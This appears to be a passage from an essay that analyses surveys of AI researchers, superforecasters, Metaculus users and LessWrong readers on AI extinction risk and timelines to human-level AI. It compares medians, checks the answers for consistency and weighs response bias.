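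The main question was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another question had the same outcome but a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The last was the main question limited to the next 100 years.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
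| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the main question, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that the result is solid because four different questions gave similar medians, and every respondent who finished had answered two of them. That is a good reply to the objection that one badly worded question produced the figures. It doesn't show that respondents considered their answers carefully, and some of the answers are inconsistent with each other.

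Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances overall. The difference may be less serious than it looks, because people favour round numbers and the share who gave at least 10% was only four percentage points higher for loss of control, which could be chance. But even equal answers would imply that researchers saw almost no danger from deliberate misuse.

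The averages conflict more clearly. The mean was 9% for an extremely bad outcome and 16.2% for the main extinction question, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also gives the 16.2% figure. The 9% figure should be the higher one, if anything, because its question assumes that HLMI arrives and gives extinction as only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Respondents probably gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they were dividing the total among five outcomes.

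Wording can matter far more than this. Grace and colleagues describe a test in which college graduates who had seen examples of the odds of very rare events gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower than those who hadn't. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by such examples. The researchers who had thought most about AI risk also gave higher probabilities, which isn't what one would expect if the high figures came from inexperience with small chances.

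#### Changes over time

The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Samples of this size would rarely differ so much by chance.

Researchers thus seem to have become less worried about extreme outcomes even as they came to expect HLMI much sooner. But the 2022 figures may have been too high. Only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023, and people who found the subject silly may have been more likely to give up.

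In December 2024, the median answer to the main extinction question was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio and the Czech site SMARTmania (*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*) both report a mean of about 18% for the 1,489 people who answered one of the three direct questions.

Only a few people had to change their answers to produce that doubling. Across the three direct questions, about 46.5% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did so in 2024. When the share passes 50%, the median jumps from one popular round number to the next. A rise of four or five points is probably more than chance, and the mean also rose by two points, so researchers had become somewhat more worried, though not twice as worried.

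They still disagreed widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey. He doesn't name the survey, but its date and median match this one's. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

#### What researchers worry about most

Respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios for the next thirty years deserved, and extinction-type scenarios ranked low. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% and 43% said the same of two scenarios involving powerful AI with badly set goals. About 70% were that concerned about AI helping dangerous groups make things such as engineered viruses. More researchers therefore seem to worry about AI-assisted plagues, which the census would presumably count as engineered pandemics, than about AI with badly set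 goals.

Portfolio also mentions a study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. This is consistent with a median of 10%, because someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of human disempowerment may still name misinformation first, since it is already happening. Asking for a main concern doesn't measure how likely respondents think a risk is, and the disaster question had the same limitation.

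Researchers' priorities also changed over time without a matching change in their probabilities, as can happen in the EA Survey. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 72% by 2024. The median chance they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022.

### The people who didn't answer

The most common objection to these surveys is that five out of six invited researchers didn't reply, and those who did may be the ones who worry about AI. In 2023, 47% of people who answered the main extinction question put the probability at 10% or more. If the share among everyone invited were 25%, then with a 15% response rate, the share among those who didn't reply would have to be about 21%, less than half the share among those who did.

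A difference that large is possible, but the organisers took several steps to prevent it. They paid respondents, which attracts people with no special interest in the subject, and revealed little about the content beforehand. They also found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. More than 90% of those who saw each question answered it, so few people skipped the ones about extinction.

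The best check on whether the survey mainly attracted people with a cause is how much respondents had thought about the subject. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, and 10.3% about its effects on society. These shares should have been much higher if people with a cause had dominated the sample. Even if that 10.3% put the risk 20 percentage points higher than everyone else did, excluding them would lower the mean by only about two points.

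These checks don't measure the opinions of people who didn't reply. Researchers of the same age, country and seniority can still differ in how seriously they take the subject, and a fee may attract curious researchers but not busy sceptics. Still, the checks make it unlikely that a small group of activists produced the result.

Self-selection can badly skew a poll that lacks such precautions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on the audience at a public Harvard event about existential risk from AI, who answered a question adapted from the main extinction question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. Most of the gap is probably due to who comes to such an event, although the form also offered ranges instead of a blank space and added the word "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed between the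 surveys. The LessWrong census depends on volunteers from a forum where people discuss AI risk every day, so in this respect its respondents are closer to the Harvard audience than to the researchers.

Paying people to reply can't remove bias in who is surveyed. Everyone on the mailing list has chosen to work on AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This would make the dates too early even if everyone replied. In all three rounds up to 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia also expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so the date partly depends on where the conferences' authors come from.

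Other polls of researchers had even lower response rates or vaguer questions. In a 2022 poll of people who publish on computational linguistics, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 327 people answered, about 5% of the target group, and "plausible" can mean a probability anywhere from 1% to 50%.

### Superforecasters and prediction platforms

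AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, puts its questions to both specialists and superforecasters.

In that tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 3% for the AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for people who worked on existential risk in general. The last group had only 15 people, and the 95% range for their median is 1.9% to 14%.

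Those figures should be lower than the researchers' 5%, since permanent disempowerment didn't count and the deadline was 2100. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 5% and 0.38%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows whether the same skill works over eight decades. However, they have less reason than AI researchers to think AI is important.

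In its newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute collects forecasts from the same people repeatedly. The panel's members disagree as widely as the researchers do. In 2025, a quarter of the members gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. According to Portfolio, the median expert expects far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

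Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build a record of accuracy, have given earlier dates than the researchers. Grace and colleagues cite the site's medians for general human-level or transformative AI, which were 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The 2023 median was eight years earlier than the researchers' HLMI date that year. They also cite a median of 2043 from Samotsvety, a group of expert forecasters. Some of the forecasts they list are about AGI and others are about AI that transforms the economy, so a difference of a few years between them means little.

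Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon have more reason to follow a question about it. Their record on other topics is only limited evidence that their AGI forecasts are reliable, for the same reason as with superforecasters.

### Comparing researchers with LessWrong's readers

Respondents to the December 2023 census gave a median date of 2040 for the singularity. Two months earlier, the researchers' date for HLMI was 2047. HLMI could exist for years before anything people would call a singularity, so the two groups' expectations may differ by more than seven years.

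AI Impacts asked two questions about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than humans at every profession, the figures were 10% and 60%. Drawing a straight line between each pair gives even odds of the speed-up after 16 years and of vastly better machines after about 24. The 2016 answers were the same, except that the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years was 50%.

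| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers: even odds of HLMI | 2061 | 2047 |
| HLMI date plus the wait for dramatically faster progress | 2077 | 2063 |
| HLMI date plus the wait for vastly superhuman machines | 2091 | 2071 |
| LessWrong readers: median singularity date | 2080 | 2040 |

In 2016, LessWrong readers and machine learning researchers predicted similar dates for roughly comparable milestones. By 2023, the readers' dates were 23 to 31 years earlier than the researchers'. The researchers' forecasts had moved 14 to 20 years earlier, while the readers' had moved 40 years earlier.

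Adding a median wait to a combined date is crude, and the wording of the questions also exaggerates the gap. The census asked for the year with even odds, as the fixed-probabilities wording does, and researchers given that wording in 2023 put HLMI at 2040. Adding the same waits to 2040 gives 2056 to 2064, which is still 16 to 24 years later than the LessWrong readers' date.

Part of the remaining difference comes from readers expecting a shorter wait between human-level AI and the singularity. In 2023, readers dated AI that can do the intellectual work of human experts to 2030 and the singularity to 2040, a gap of ten years, whereas the researchers' answers imply a gap of 16 to 24 years. The rest comes from readers expecting human-level AI in 2030, while the researchers expected it in 2040. That ten-year difference may partly reflect the different milestones, since HLMI also requires machines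 to do physical tasks and to do everything more cheaply than people.

The questions also set different conditions. Census respondents assumed that a singularity would happen, whereas researchers assumed only that science would continue without major disruption and had to include any other doubts in their probabilities. This makes the census date earlier. The size of the effect depends on the number of doubters, which neither survey reports.

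#### Catastrophe

The census and the AI Impacts survey both ran in December 2024, and their answers on catastrophe were as follows:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers: any disaster that kills over 90% of people by 2100 | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| Researchers: extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | 1% | 10% | 25% |

The census counts every kind of disaster, so its figures should be higher, but other disasters could hardly explain a difference of 20 points. In the 2022 tournament, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, a category that included AI and required the deaths of only 10% of humanity. The chance that something other than AI kills 90% of humanity should be well below that. A researcher who agreed with the specialists about those other disasters and put the risk from AI at 10% would give a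 total well under 30%.

Two other differences between the questions, however, should have made the researchers' answers higher. The researchers' main question had no deadline, and it covered outcomes where people survive but lose control of their future, which the census would count as survival. Unless LessWrong's readers were extraordinarily worried about something else, they were therefore almost certainly more pessimistic about AI than the researchers.

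The researchers' question had no deadline, which may also explain why the two groups' answers changed differently. The census's median chance of catastrophe rose from 20% in 2014 to 35% in late 2023, while the researchers' median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023. The census question had a 2100 deadline, so earlier singularity dates could have raised its figure by themselves. The researchers were asked about the long run, so expecting HLMI sooner didn't give them the same reason to change their answer.

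Asking both groups the same questions would avoid these adjustments. The 2017 LessWrong survey apparently tried this, but its results can't be found.
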